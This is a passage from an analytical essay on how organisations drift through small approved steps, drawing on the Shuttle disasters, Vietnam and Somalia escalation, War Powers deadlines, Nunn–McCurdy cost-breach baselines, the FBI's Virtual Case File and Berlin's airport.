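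The Thiokol engineers who opposed the Challenger launch gave an account closer to the commission's. Roger Boisjoly described how, during a private discussion the evening before the launch, a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without the engineers. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch, and a manager in Utah signed it instead. Both men blamed managers for overriding technical advice under pressure from their customer.

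These accounts can be partly reconciled because they concern different periods. Shared belief explains well why so many competent people, including engineers who later objected, cleared flights for years. It is a weaker explanation for the final evening, when the people closest to the evidence no longer shared the belief and lost the argument to people with more power. Vaughan includes hierarchy in her theory, but giving hierarchy a larger role leaves normalization explaining less of the outcome.

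Columbia raises the same difficulty. On 22 January, Ham asked by email whether foam was too light ever to endanger the Orbiter. One manager answered "NO". A tile specialist wrote that a large enough piece could burn a hole through the skin at perhaps 200 to 400 of the 23,000 tile locations on the underside, but he expected only the shallow gouges seen before. So the managers knew that foam could destroy a Shuttle, but they had come to assume that each new strike would resemble the earlier ones. Ham called the October argument for flying "lousy", though she had attended the review that accepted it.

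Not everybody followed the rules, either. Programme requirements called for the management team to meet every day, but it met five times in the sixteen-day mission. NASA's procedures also called for the Debris Assessment Team to have a formal status tying it to the programme's managers, but nobody gave it one. The engineers were the most clearly obedient. Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team, wrote an email calling the refusal of pictures "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads.

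Columbia is also weaker confirmation of the theory than it first appears. Vaughan joined the Board's staff and wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents, so the Board did not reach her conclusion independently. Her account of the foam also differs from the Board's. The Board describes early engineers as extremely concerned about debris, but Vaughan writes in a note that NASA had planned for tile damage as a maintenance task since the design stage, and that no trail of worried memos exists. If she is right, NASA never went through the step she considered critical for the O-rings, the first acceptance of a shocking deviation. The record would still show that procedures gradually loosened.

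### The charge of hindsight

Almost every Shuttle flight produced anomalies on many parts, and most of them never destroyed anything. NASA did stop flights for problems that looked plainly dangerous, such as cracks in a main-engine fuel duct. Investigators looking back from an accident will nearly always find earlier warnings that were accepted, but they could have found similar warnings for parts that never failed. Vaughan acknowledges that researchers know little about organisations that began accepting deviations and then stopped. Without those cases, nobody can say how often an accepted deviation ends in disaster, and the theory may fit every accident in hindsight without helping to predict any.

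A good reply can examine the grounds people had for accepting an anomaly, without needing to identify which anomaly would prove fatal. Engineers did not know why foam came off. They could not explain why only the left ramp shed it, and later tests ruled out the mechanisms they had suspected most. They used the Crater model far outside the range in which it had been tested. Apart from a requirement that nobody enforced, there was no set amount of foam loss that would have stopped the flights.

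The record of success was also much weaker evidence than it seemed. The case for flying STS-113 cited 112 flights without dangerous damage, but only three of these were known to have lost ramp foam, and the others were little evidence of what ramp foam could do. Even if each such loss had a 1-in-3 chance of destroying the Shuttle, it would survive all three about 30% of the time. The October strike added little evidence, since the foam had hit a booster and not the Orbiter.

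Anyone at NASA could have made these criticisms in 2002, without knowing that Columbia would be lost. But they would not have singled out foam. Many other accepted Shuttle anomalies might have failed the same checks, though nobody seems to have applied them to the full list. NASA could not have grounded the fleet for every anomaly that failed, so failing a check is a reason to investigate, which can take far fewer resources than grounding the fleet. In 1990 the risk analysts Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated the chance of losing an Orbiter through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight, and attributed about 85% of that risk to 15% of the tile area. Their study did not cover the carbon panels on the wing's leading edge, but it showed how to concentrate effort where damage mattered most. NASA praised the study but, in the Board's view, never fully used it.

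The refusal to photograph Columbia's wing is harder to excuse than the decision to keep flying. Turning the shuttle for the pictures would have interrupted some experiments. Ham thought nothing could be done about any damage, but the Board later worked out a rescue and a repair that might have saved the crew.

### What Rasmussen, Snook and Dekker add

Vaughan explains how a group comes to accept a deviation, but says less about why deviations so often go in the dangerous direction. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen addressed that question in his 1997 paper "Risk Management in a Dynamic Society". He pictured everyday work as moving in a space with three boundaries: financial failure, an unbearable workload and loss of safety. Managers push people away from financial failure, and people's own wish to save effort pushes them away from an unbearable workload. Both pressures tend to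 move work towards the safety boundary, which is usually the hardest to see. Falling budgets and the Node 2 date fit this picture closely. Rasmussen advised making the safety boundary visible and teaching people to handle work near it, because campaigns urging more care only counter the pressures temporarily, and the pressures continue after the campaign ends.

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, examines how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Each unit had gradually adapted the written rules to its own work. This "practical drift" caused little trouble while the units had little to do with one another, but when their work suddenly depended on close coordination, each assumed that the others still followed the original rules. A running total kept by one group would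 miss this problem, because each group's departure can be tolerable until it combines with another's. NASA had a milder version, in which the people responsible for the tank treated foam loss as no safety issue, while other people were responsible for the Orbiter that the foam struck.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker brings many of these ideas together in *Drift into Failure* (2011). His most useful addition is that regulators and safety departments, which are meant to prevent drift, can make a small step look safer than it is by approving it, because they work with the same data and under some of the same pressures as the people they oversee. One of his main examples is an Alaska Airlines crash in 2000, which came after the airline had repeatedly lengthened the intervals between maintenance checks and the regulator had accepted the changes. At NASA, the 99% estimate came from the safety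 office. Dekker is wary of searching for a single broken part or person, since each decision in a complex system can make sense in its immediate context. That makes his theory harder to test than the others and of little help to a reviewer deciding whether to refuse a particular request.

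## Vietnam and Somalia: military missions enlarged in steps

Unlike NASA's managers, who approved each flight because they had come to think the damage was safe, the presidents who enlarged the American war in Vietnam often approved steps that advisers had told them would not be enough. The United States had fewer than 1,000 military personnel in South Vietnam at the start of 1961, 184,314 at the end of 1965, and later more than half a million. People who knew the secret record disagreed about whether the leaders foresaw this escalation. The answer matters because a running total helps only if the people approving each step do not already know it.

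### From advisers to 44 battalions

The United States gradually changed its means in Vietnam but hardly changed its aim, which was to keep communist North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, the communist-led guerrillas in the South, from taking over South Vietnam. The policy statement *Reassessment of U.S. Objectives in South Vietnam* (1964) called for "an independent non-Communist South Vietnam", and the former Pentagon analyst Daniel Ellsberg, in *Papers on the War* (1972), traced the same policy back to 1950.

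*Phase I in the Build-Up of U.S. Forces* records the decisions of 1965 almost day by day. It is part of the Pentagon Papers, the secret Defense Department history that Daniel Ellsberg leaked in 1971. Battalion counts for the last two steps include allied troops.

| Step | Force level | Stated purpose | What leaders compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–1963: advisers and support units | From under 1,000 to about 16,000 | Help South Vietnam fight its own war | A proposal to send combat troops |
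| August 1964: Tonkin Gulf Resolution and an air strike | Little change | Answer reported attacks on American ships | The attacks themselves |
| February 1965: sustained bombing of the North | About 23,000 | Make North Vietnam stop supporting the war in the South | Single reprisal raids |
| March 1965: two Marine battalions | 3,500 Marines added | Guard the Da Nang air base | The needs of the bombing campaign |
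| 1 April 1965: two more battalions, up to 20,000 support troops, a new mission | 33,000 by 20 April | Let the Marines fight, within limits | Withdrawal, far heavier bombing, or three divisions |
| 20 April 1965: plan for 17 battalions | 82,000 Americans | Deny the enemy victory | The four battalions already there |
| July 1965: 44 battalions | 125,000 Americans announced, more planned | Prevent collapse, then win | Ceilings of 72,000 or 85,000 |

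Leaders often measured a step against a larger one they had just refused, rather than against the current baseline. In November 1961 General Maxwell Taylor and Walt Rostow, two of President Kennedy's advisers, proposed sending combat troops to Vietnam, and Kennedy sent advisers instead. Leslie Gelb, who directed the task force that wrote the Pentagon Papers, pointed out in *The New York Review of Books* in 1971 that Kennedy went only halfway at first but gradually went well beyond what Taylor had recommended. In the spring of 1965 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, asked President Johnson for three divisions. He gave them two battalions, much less than they had requested but enough to double the number of battalions there.

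Congress had given up its main chance to set a limit. In August 1964, President Johnson reported two North Vietnamese attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, the second of which probably never happened. Congress responded with a resolution that let the president "take all necessary steps, including the use of armed force". The resolution set no ceiling on troops and no end date, so no later troop increase could exceed what Congress had authorized.

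One step could also create the need for another. After Johnson decided to bomb the North, he concluded that the air bases needed American ground troops to protect them, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *President Johnson Orders the Marine Corps to Land at Da Nang*. Taylor, by then ambassador in Saigon, accepted two battalions but cabled at the end of February that the United States should send no more, and that Vietnamese troops should eventually replace them. Before the end of March, General William Westmoreland, the American commander, wanted the equivalent of two divisions. In May, Taylor himself told Washington that the country could absorb 80,000 foreign troops, though he recommended a pause before sending more.

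The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 328* (1965) records Johnson's decision of 1 April to let the Marines go beyond guarding bases, and his wish that the changes be understood "as being gradual and wholly consistent with existing policy". Three weeks later, a State Department official told Taylor that Washington meant to announce deployments one by one rather than reveal the whole 17-battalion plan at once. On 9 June the White House was still denying any recent change in the troops' mission. Johnson was therefore presenting the war to the public in smaller steps than he was considering, which comes close to deliberate salami-slicing.

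### A dissenter who foresaw the total

George Ball, the second-ranking official in the State Department, opposed the July decision and has received much praise for it. *Going to War in Vietnam* (White, 2007) gives a less flattering account. In November 1961 Ball warned Kennedy that the Taylor–Rostow plan would put 300,000 men in "the paddies and jungles" within five years. Kennedy told him he was "crazier than Hell" and that it wasn't going to happen, but five years later more than 300,000 were there. This is some of the best evidence that an approver would have refused the outcome if offered it whole, although Kennedy was rejecting the forecast and never had to say what he would do if it were right.

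Ball then attended 25 meetings with Kennedy on Vietnam without raising a similar objection. He helped draft the Tonkin Gulf Resolution. In February 1965 he did not speak against the bombing, because he thought the others had already made up their minds. He was saving his influence for occasions when it might count. That was sensible enough at any one meeting, but it meant that the person who had predicted where the steps would lead went along with most of them.

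Ball did try to have the policy reviewed again. In October 1964 he wrote a 67-page memorandum that questioned its assumptions and compared four courses: carrying on, sending troops, bombing and negotiating. The memorandum horrified Robert McNamara, the defense secretary. Ball did not send it to Johnson, who was campaigning for election, and Johnson received it only on 24 February 1965, after he had decided on sustained bombing. Johnson found it fascinating and called a meeting to discuss it. McNamara argued that Ball exaggerated the difficulties, and the policy did not change. Johnson approved the Marines for Da Nang that week.

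In *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam*, a memorandum of 1 July, Ball (1965) argued that the next step would be harder to reverse than the earlier ones. He warned that heavy casualties would begin "a well-nigh irreversible process", because the United States could not then stop short of its aims without humiliation. According to the Pentagon Papers, Washington could have halted the bombing almost as easily as it began, but officials knew that ground troops would be much harder to withdraw, a difference that a tally giving every step equal weight would have missed.

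In a later interview for WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, Ball recalled telling Johnson that he would lose control as escalation went on, because each move would provoke another from the other side. If so, Washington could not know how many troops it would need, even with an accurate count of its own forces.

In *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops*, Johnson wrote that his advisers shared Ball's anxieties but that most worried more about the consequences of leaving. Famous Trials reproduces the rough weights that John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, had given the American aims: 70% to avoid a humiliating defeat, 20% to keep territory out of Chinese hands and 10% to help the South Vietnamese live better and more freely. Each deployment put more American prestige at stake, so on McNaughton's weights it also strengthened the case for the next one. Psychologists have since run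 experiments on this tendency for one commitment to encourage another.

### Quagmire or stalemate machine

The historian Arthur Schlesinger, a former aide to Kennedy, gave the classic statement of the "quagmire" reading of the Vietnam War in *The Bitter Heritage*. He wrote that each step was "reasonably regarded at the time as the last that would be necessary". On this account, the leaders were much like the warehouse reviewer who sees only the latest 4%, and someone who kept showing them the total might have saved them.

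Ellsberg proposed a set of rules, which he called the "stalemate machine", that would reproduce what presidents did in each crisis from 1950 to 1968. Above all, a president must not lose South Vietnam to communism before the next election. He should also avoid ten drastic actions, including bombing the North, sending combat troops, calling up reserves and using nuclear weapons, unless he needs one of them to prevent that loss. When defeat threatens, he breaks only as many of these prohibitions as he must to make losing unlikely for the next six months, roughly from the least severe up. The result is a long series of minimal steps that nobody expects to win the war.

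Ellsberg's model also explains the optimistic reports that seem to support Schlesinger. After an escalation, the crisis eases, the news improves for a while, and officials begin to believe the hopeful things they have been telling the public. In this model, optimism is mostly a result of escalation, not its cause. The events of 1965 fit this well. The bombing and the first Marines followed a crisis in February, the Pentagon Papers describe almost three months of "euphoria" in the spring, and the July decision came after heavy defeats and the fall of the Saigon government in June. But Ellsberg built his rules to match events he already knew about, so the fit is weaker evidence for his model than it seems.

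Gelb took a position between the two. He agreed that presidents did the minimum they thought necessary at each stage, and that the minimum kept growing. But he thought Ellsberg overstated the role of elections and went beyond the evidence in claiming that leaders foresaw disaster. In Gelb's view, they continued "with a mixture of hope and doom" because they believed that losing Vietnam would invite communist advances elsewhere and a political backlash at home. Gelb and Betts (1979) developed this view in *The Irony of Vietnam*, arguing that the decision-making system had worked, in that presidents heard the pessimists, considered the alternatives and achieved their aim of avoiding defeat for the time being.

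The documents on July 1965 mostly support Ellsberg and Gelb. The Pentagon Papers conclude that the main participants "knew the choices and understood the consequences" and saw the 44 battalions as the threshold of a land war in Asia. Gelb ran the task force that reached this conclusion, so it is not independent support for his view, but messages from the time also support it. In June Westmoreland told his superiors there was no assurance that the enemy would change plans whatever the United States did in the next six months. In mid-July he told McNamara that he would need another 24 battalions in 1966 to take the offensive, so those who heard this could not have thought the 44 would be the last.

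Schlesinger's reading fits the earlier steps better. Taylor seems to have thought that two battalions could be enough. The Pentagon Papers' *Part IV C 1* describes how officials in 1964 kept adding minor measures that could not have achieved their aims. They also planned more pressure on the North without making similar plans for American ground troops in the South. There were warnings, including the CIA director's prediction on 2 April 1965 that the United States would get stuck in a war it could not win. But even Gelb accepts that very few people imagined what Vietnam would be like by 1968. By July 1965 the leaders seem to have known which way they were going and that there was more to come, but not how much.

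So Johnson would have learned little from a better running total that summer. His staff were counting battalions, and he had two proposals for a fixed ceiling, neither of which he chose. Ball wanted to hold the force at 15 battalions and 72,000 men and then withdraw. William Bundy, another State Department official, suggested 18 battalions and 85,000 men while diplomats looked for a way out.

Congress and the public, however, were hearing about the war one deployment at a time. On 28 July Johnson announced that American troop strength would rise to 125,000 and that he would send more if necessary. Two days later the Joint Chiefs had a plan for 193,587, about 55% more. A running total would have been most useful to the legislators who had voted for the war in 1964.

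### Somalia, 1992–1993

In Somalia the UN Security Council widened the mission openly and in writing. Civil war had led to famine, and on 3 December 1992 the Council passed Resolution 794, which authorized an American-led force to secure the delivery of aid. The United States sent about 25,000 troops. On 26 March 1993, in Resolution 814, the Council set up a UN force to take over from them and gave it a much larger job, including disarming the factions and helping Somalis rebuild their political institutions and economy.

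On 5 June gunmen killed two dozen Pakistani peacekeepers. The UN blamed the militia of Mohamed Farah Aidid, one of the main faction leaders. The next day, in Resolution 837, the Council called for the arrest and punishment of those responsible, and it "reaffirmed" that Resolution 814 already authorized this. The Council thus added the hunt for a faction leader to the mandate as something it had already approved in March. American special forces arrived in August to carry it out. On 3 October they raided a meeting of Aidid's lieutenants in Mogadishu, and Somali fighters shot down two helicopters. Eighteen American soldiers died in the battle, along with hundreds of Somalis. President Clinton announced within days that American forces would leave by the end of March 1994.

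Somalia made "mission creep" a common term, though "creep" doesn't quite fit a mandate that the Council enlarged by public vote. It better describes what happened in Washington, where many people still thought of the operation as famine relief. By the summer the United States had only a few thousand soldiers in Somalia, far fewer than in December, so anyone watching troop numbers would have seen the commitment shrinking while its aims became more dangerous. A test for cumulative change in a military mission therefore has to cover the mission's aims as well as its size.

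### The War Powers Resolution

By then, Congress had a law meant to prevent another Vietnam, the War Powers Resolution, which it had passed over President Nixon's veto in 1973. The law requires a president who acts without a declaration of war to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities or where hostilities are clearly imminent, or of sending combat-equipped forces into a foreign country. The same requirement applies to sending forces "in numbers which substantially enlarge" the combat-equipped forces already there, according to the statute's text on GovInfo.

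This last rule compares new arrivals with the forces already in the country, so it can miss a gradual build-up. The statute also gives no figure for "substantially". On 1 July and 6 July 1965, single Marine battalions joined the nine American battalions then in Vietnam. Neither arrival increased the number of battalions by more than about 11%, and a president could have argued that neither increase was substantial. The rule would also have missed the expansion of the mission in Somalia, because troop numbers there were falling.

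Reporting an enlargement also does not limit how long the forces can stay. Only hostilities start the 60-day clock, after which the president must withdraw the forces unless Congress has authorized the operation. He can take up to 30 more days if he needs them to withdraw safely. The clock is supposed to start when a report on hostilities is due, even if the president never submits one, but presidents have avoided conceding that one is due. The Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* counts 168 reports from 1975 to March 2017, of which only one cited the hostilities provision. That report, on the 1975 rescue of the crew of the merchant ship *Mayaguez*, came after the operation was over. In July 1993, with American troops fighting in Mogadishu, the State Department told Congress that intermittent engagements did not require withdrawal under the clock, in effect judging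 each fight separately.

The war with Iran in 2026 led to a dispute about whether a ceasefire affects the count. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, and President Trump notified Congress on 2 March, which put the deadline at 1 May. As Lawfare noted, his first report did not cite the hostilities provision, but a second letter, on 1 May, acknowledged that hostilities had begun on 28 February. On 30 April, according to OPB's *Republicans say they will defer to Trump on Iran war* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a hearing that in a ceasefire the clock "pauses or stops". The letter of 1 May went further and claimed that the ceasefire of 7 April had terminated the hostilities.

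By 7 April, 36 of the 60 days had passed. If the clock had only paused, a president who resumed the war would have 24 days left. If the hostilities had ended, he could argue for a new 60 days, and do so again after the next ceasefire. This is rebaselining applied to time, and with enough ceasefires it could let a war go on for years without reaching the 60-day limit.

The administration's argument has some merit, since Congress has no need to vote on ending a war that is really over. But early in May, Iranian forces fired on US Navy vessels and American forces destroyed several small boats. The Washington Examiner's *The long unanswered question of the War Powers Act’s constitutionality* reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, counted more than ten attempted attacks on American forces and described them all as "below the threshold of restarting major combat operations".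 The resolution, however, refers to hostilities, not major combat. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* rejects the termination argument and regards the war as a violation of both the deadline and the Constitution.

The clock may also have encouraged people to treat 60 days as an allowance. In Brookings' *The Iran war and the War Powers Resolution*, the lawyer Tess Bridgeman argues that the limit is only a backstop and that Trump should have sought authorization on the first day. Agreement about the dates would not have settled much, because Republicans in Congress said as the deadline arrived that they would defer to the president. Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, blames the growth of presidential war-making on decades of silence from Congress and the retreat of the courts.

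## Defence programmes, an FBI computer system and Berlin's airport: growth in cost and scope

Congress has dealt with rebaselining more directly in weapons spending than in war powers. Under the Nunn–McCurdy Act, the Defense Department must tell Congress when the unit cost of a major weapons programme rises substantially. Officials measure the increase from both the current baseline and the original one, so they apply a step test and a cumulative test together.

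### Two baselines in one law

The main measure is a programme's total cost for development, procurement and construction, divided by the number of units. A second measure includes only procurement costs. The U.S. Code's *Cost growth definitions; applicability of reporting requirements; constant base year dollars* sets two levels of breach. A breach is "significant" if costs grow at least 15% over the current baseline or 30% over the original, and "critical" if they grow at least 25% over the current baseline or 50% over the original. Officials calculate growth in constant dollars to exclude general inflation.

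Suppose a missile starts with an approved unit cost of $100 million. The cost rises by 14%, officials accept the explanation and approve a new baseline, and this happens three more times.

| Round | Unit cost | Growth over the current baseline | Growth over the original baseline | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $114.0 million | 14% | 14.0% | None |
| 2 | $130.0 million | 14% | 29.96% | None, by a hair |
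| 3 | $148.2 million | 14% | 48.2% | Significant |
| 4 | $168.9 million | 14% | 68.9% | Critical |

No round reaches the 15% limit on growth over the current baseline. Before 2006 the law used only that baseline, so the missile could have become 69% more expensive without a breach. Programmes did rebaseline in this way, and GAO had complained about it. In January 2006 Congress added the original baseline as a second point of comparison. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2016) describes this as one of the most significant changes to the law.

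Congress also had to stop officials from revising the original baseline. The definition that the Department of Defense uses fixes that baseline before development begins, "without adjustment or revision". The only exception is for a programme whose growth has passed the critical threshold, which may then be given a new "original" baseline, returning its measured growth to zero.

Congress did the same when it changed the law. If a programme was already more than 50% over its original baseline, a transition rule in the U.S. Code treated its current baseline as the original from then on. The programme's reports to Congress still had to show the first estimate beside the new one, although the first no longer had legal consequences.

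After a critical breach, the law presumes that the Defense Department will end the programme. The secretary can keep it by certifying, among other things, that it is essential to national security and that no cheaper alternative would meet the need. The department must also explain the root cause of the growth in a 60-day review, according to RAND (2011), a research organisation that has carried out some of these root-cause studies.

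This is a much stronger rule than anything NASA had for foam or O-rings, but it covers only part of what can go wrong. The Congressional Research Service notes that it omits the cost of operating and supporting a weapon, and that Congress may hear of a breach too late to do much about it. Unit cost also doesn't measure performance, so managers could stay under the limit by dropping features. A watchdog group's fact sheet, *Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight*, criticises the rule for letting the secretary reinstate a programme however large the overrun.

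### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is the Air Force's planned replacement for its Minuteman III nuclear missiles. Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026) puts the original cost estimate at about $77.7 billion. The Pentagon approved full development in September 2020 and declared a critical cost breach in January 2024, when the programme was expected to cost about $160 billion. The increase came mainly from the rising price of building silos and launch control centres across the Great Plains.

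In July 2024 the Pentagon decided that the missile was too important to cancel. It ordered a restructuring, which it thought could hold the cost to $140.9 billion, and revoked the 2020 approval and its baselines. The Air Force expects a new approval by the end of 2026. General Dale White, who runs the programme, had promised a new cost estimate by the summer, according to Defense Daily's *Sentinel Cost Estimate To Be Provided This Summer*, but Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* (2026) reported in September that the estimate was still not ready.

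The breach did force a broad new review. According to Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026), GAO considers the restructuring a chance to fix deficiencies in the performance requirements and the launch facility design. GAO also found that, after years of development, the Air Force and its contractor had no final software design or delivery schedule. The first flight has slipped by about four years, to March 2028, and the old Minuteman missiles may have to stay in service until 2050.

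Defense Secretary Hegseth created White's post in August 2025 in response to divided responsibility. Air Force News Service's *Delivering deterrence* (2026) describes it as a single accountable authority over work that several organisations used to coordinate in sequence. One person is now clearly responsible for the total, but the post's stated purpose is to make decisions faster, which could as easily speed up the approval of changes as restrain them.

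The new approval will also bring new baselines. The department might adopt $140.9 billion, which is 81% above the first estimate of $77.7 billion. If it did, and the number of missiles stayed the same, the 25% test would permit growth to about $176 billion, or 2.3 times the first estimate, before the next critical breach. Resetting the baseline may be unavoidable, since a limit that a programme has already passed can't restrain it further. Congress would still need the first estimate to judge whether the original decision was a good one.

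Congress has not relaxed the law in response. In December 2024 it ordered the Pentagon to produce similar cost reports for highly classified programmes, and in March 2026 the U.S. Code section *Unit cost reports* still required checks for breaches.

### The FBI's Virtual Case File

The FBI had no such limit in 2001, when it began Trilogy, a programme to modernise its computers. The new hardware and networks arrived late but were usable. The Virtual Case File, software that was to replace paper files in FBI investigations, never went into general use. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization* (2005) describes how the plan changed after the FBI signed the contracts.

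In June 2001 the FBI hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) for a fairly modest job, which included giving agents access to the old case system through a web browser. After the attacks of 11 September, the FBI decided that it needed a completely new system, not just better access to the obsolete one. FBI staff and contractors met between January and June 2002 to work out what the new system should do, when SAIC was already under contract. The FBI was reimbursing SAIC's costs and had set no firm completion milestones or penalties for missing them. One of the FBI's project managers estimated that Trilogy's scope had grown by about 80%.

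The inspector general did not criticise the decision to build a new system, which was large, open and reasonable. The trouble came more from the many smaller changes that followed. At a February 2005 hearing, recorded in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Information Technology Modernization Program, Trilogy* (2005), Senator Patrick Leahy counted 36 contract modifications, five chief information officers and, reportedly, ten project managers. SAIC told the senators that FBI agents would often look at a piece of the software, reject it and ask for something else, and that each change affected related parts of the design. The company had complained about the effect on cost and schedule, but admitted that it "failed to get the cumulative effect of these changes across" to the FBI. SAIC had an obvious interest in blaming its customer, so this admission, which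 counts against the company, is more credible than the rest of its account.

SAIC delivered a first version of the Virtual Case File in December 2003. The FBI identified 17 deficiencies, then 59, and eventually about 400, though SAIC maintained that some of the first 17 were really new requirements. Finishing the work would have taken another year and $56 million. The FBI gave up in March 2005 and started a replacement called Sentinel, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Pre-Acquisition Planning* (2006). FBI director Robert Mueller had told senators that about $170 million had gone into the project. He subtracted $53.3 million of usable services and equipment and $12.2 million not yet spent, and put the loss at $104.5 million.

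Trilogy's budget is a real case of the arithmetic in the missile example. It began at $379.8 million. In January 2002 Congress added $78 million (20.5%) to speed up the work. A transfer of $110.9 million from other FBI funds then raised the new total by 24.2%, and two small additions raised it by another 2.2%. Nunn–McCurdy doesn't apply to the FBI and measures unit costs rather than total budgets, but by its thresholds none of these three increases would have been a critical breach of the budget just before it. Yet the final budget of $581.1 million was 53% above the original. Despite the $78 million added for speed, the contractor finished the hardware and networks only slightly before the original deadline.

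Changing requirements can't explain the whole failure. In January 2004, outside engineers found 37 basic design flaws. One was that a server's backup sat directly below it, so a spilled can of soda could have knocked out both. SAIC had eight teams writing code in parallel and conceded it had not held them to common standards. The Aerospace Corporation, which reviewed the software for the FBI, blamed a lack of engineering discipline and recommended starting again. SAIC replied that Aerospace had judged an unfinished version. Both sides may be partly right, since a team that keeps rebuilding for new requirements has less time to engineer anything well.

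The inspector general recommended freezing the critical requirements before signing another contract. Freezing them in June 2001 would have given the FBI a web page for a system it no longer wanted. The more useful part of the advice is that the FBI needed a firm baseline against which to measure changes. It had none for the first years of Trilogy, so nobody could have said precisely how much the project had changed.

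### What a change order leaves out

Builders and software contractors usually handle changes through change orders, which are written amendments to a contract that add, remove or alter work and normally adjust the price and deadline to match. On a large project, a change-control board decides which changes to accept. Its members typically come from engineering, finance and the departments that will use the result. Engineers use similar boards to protect the approved design of safety-critical equipment.

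The board usually sees a price for each change, based on the labour and materials it needs. This price often leaves out the effect on the rest of the project. Crews may have to stop and come back later, designers may have to revise drawings that other trades are already using, and testers may have to repeat tests the system had already passed.

Suppose a board approves ten changes, each of which would cost $100,000 on its own, and each pair of changes costs another $20,000 to reconcile. Ten changes make 45 pairs, so reconciling them adds $900,000 to the expected $1 million. The first change costs $100,000, but the tenth costs $280,000 because the engineers have to reconcile it with the other nine.

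The board could avoid this error without a cumulative test if it priced each change against the design as altered so far. The ten prices would then add up to the correct $1.9 million. But the estimator would have to know about all the earlier changes, and some disruption becomes clear only once the work is under way. Even with perfect prices, the board could still approve changes one at a time whose total it would have refused at the start.

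In a 1988 thesis at Concordia University in Montreal, Charles Leonard analysed 90 cases from 57 construction projects and found that the larger the share of working hours spent on change orders, the more productivity fell on the unchanged work. In 1997, William Ibbs, an engineering professor at Berkeley, found a similar pattern in 104 projects. In 2005, using 162 projects, he reported that late changes reduced productivity more than early changes of the same size. This makes sense, because there is more finished work to undo late in a project.

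These results support the general idea better than they support any particular number. Leonard's cases all came from contract disputes, where the disruption was presumably worse than usual, and contractors have used curves like his to claim compensation. Much of the data came from companies reporting on their own projects. A poor original design also leads to many changes and slows the crews down, so projects with many changes would have low productivity even if the changes themselves did no harm. American tribunals for government contract disputes accept that many changes can do more damage together than separately, but generally want evidence of how this happened and won't infer it from the number of change orders.

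### Berlin's airport and its smoke extraction

At Berlin Brandenburg Airport, the changes affected the fire-protection system, on which the whole building depended. The airport belongs to the states of Berlin and Brandenburg and the German federal government. While builders were working on the terminal, the airport company and these owners kept enlarging it, including by adding more shops and side pavilions for passenger checks. The company planned to open the airport in June 2012 but cancelled less than four weeks beforehand because the fire-protection system was not ready. The airport opened in October 2020.

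Adding shops and pavilions affects fire protection because smoke extraction depends on the shape of the whole building. Fans have to draw smoke out of each area while fresh air comes in from elsewhere, and the controls have to open the right flaps and close the right doors wherever a fire starts. A new wall changes the path of the air, and a new shop needs detectors, sprinklers and cables, which engineers have to add to the control system before testing it again. In Berlin, some of the smoke was supposed to travel down through the basement levels, where the ducts had to share space with other services.

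In a written answer to the state parliament, *Mehrkosten und Probleme wegen Rauchabzugsanlage durch den Keller des BER Terminals* ("Extra costs and problems from smoke extraction through the cellar of the BER terminal"), the Berlin government said that the general planner had designed the smoke extraction system after considering alternatives, and that the airport company had approved it on technical and financial grounds. It said that only later revisions to the plans and changes during construction had made parts of the system more complex and more expensive. If this is right, the original approval was sound and the later changes caused the trouble. But the government was one of the airport's owners and was answering for a design that critics were already calling a mistake, so its account doesn't settle whether the basement route was a good idea.

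The Landesrechnungshof Brandenburg, the state's audit office, found that the airport company had trouble keeping track of the project as a whole. Its *LRH Bericht BER* (2015) recounts that in January 2013 monitors working for the guarantors of the airport's loans recommended a fundamental check of all the planning and construction. They thought it pointless to name an opening date before the company had a consistent plan that the building authority could approve. A progress report the next month could not give a date or a cost for fixing many of the defects. Every year from 2010 to 2013, the company's financial auditors had reported that separate units planned and monitored the construction, the airport's operations and its long-term finances, using tools that were not integrated. The Landesrechnungshof marked its findings as provisional because the ministry concerned had not yet responded.

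The Berlin parliament set up an inquiry in September 2012, but basic facts about the changes remained hard to establish. Two years later, in *BER-Debakel CX*, one of its members, Delius (2014), formally asked the government how many planning changes there had been since 2012. The motion for a second inquiry, submitted to the Abgeordnetenhaus Berlin in the next parliamentary term, again included questions about changes to the building's technical systems. The company may have had its own list, but the parliament evidently had no running total it could rely on.

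Even a complete list of the changes would not have shown whether the smoke could still get out. That depended on how the changes combined, as with the canals and wells in the Everglades, and a reviewer could have approved the cost and floor area of every change without learning the answer. In January 2013 the monitors in effect called for a re-review. By then most of the terminal was standing, so the company had to compare the plans with the building as well as with one another.

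### Were the first estimates simply too low?

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies very large projects, offers a different explanation for most overruns. In a 2002 article, "Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects", he and two colleagues examined 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels. Almost nine in ten had cost more than estimated when the decision to build was made, and the 258 projects had cost 28% more on average. The estimates had not improved in 70 years. They argued that honest mistakes would include overestimates as well as underestimates, and would shrink as planners learned. They concluded that planners and promoters had often kept estimates low on purpose to get projects approved. In later work Flyvbjerg gave more weight to ordinary optimism.

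On this view, a cost that rises by small steps may only be catching up with what the project was always going to cost. The approvers' mistake would be accepting a low estimate at the start, not letting their standards slip later. Tighter control of changes would then help little compared with a better first estimate.

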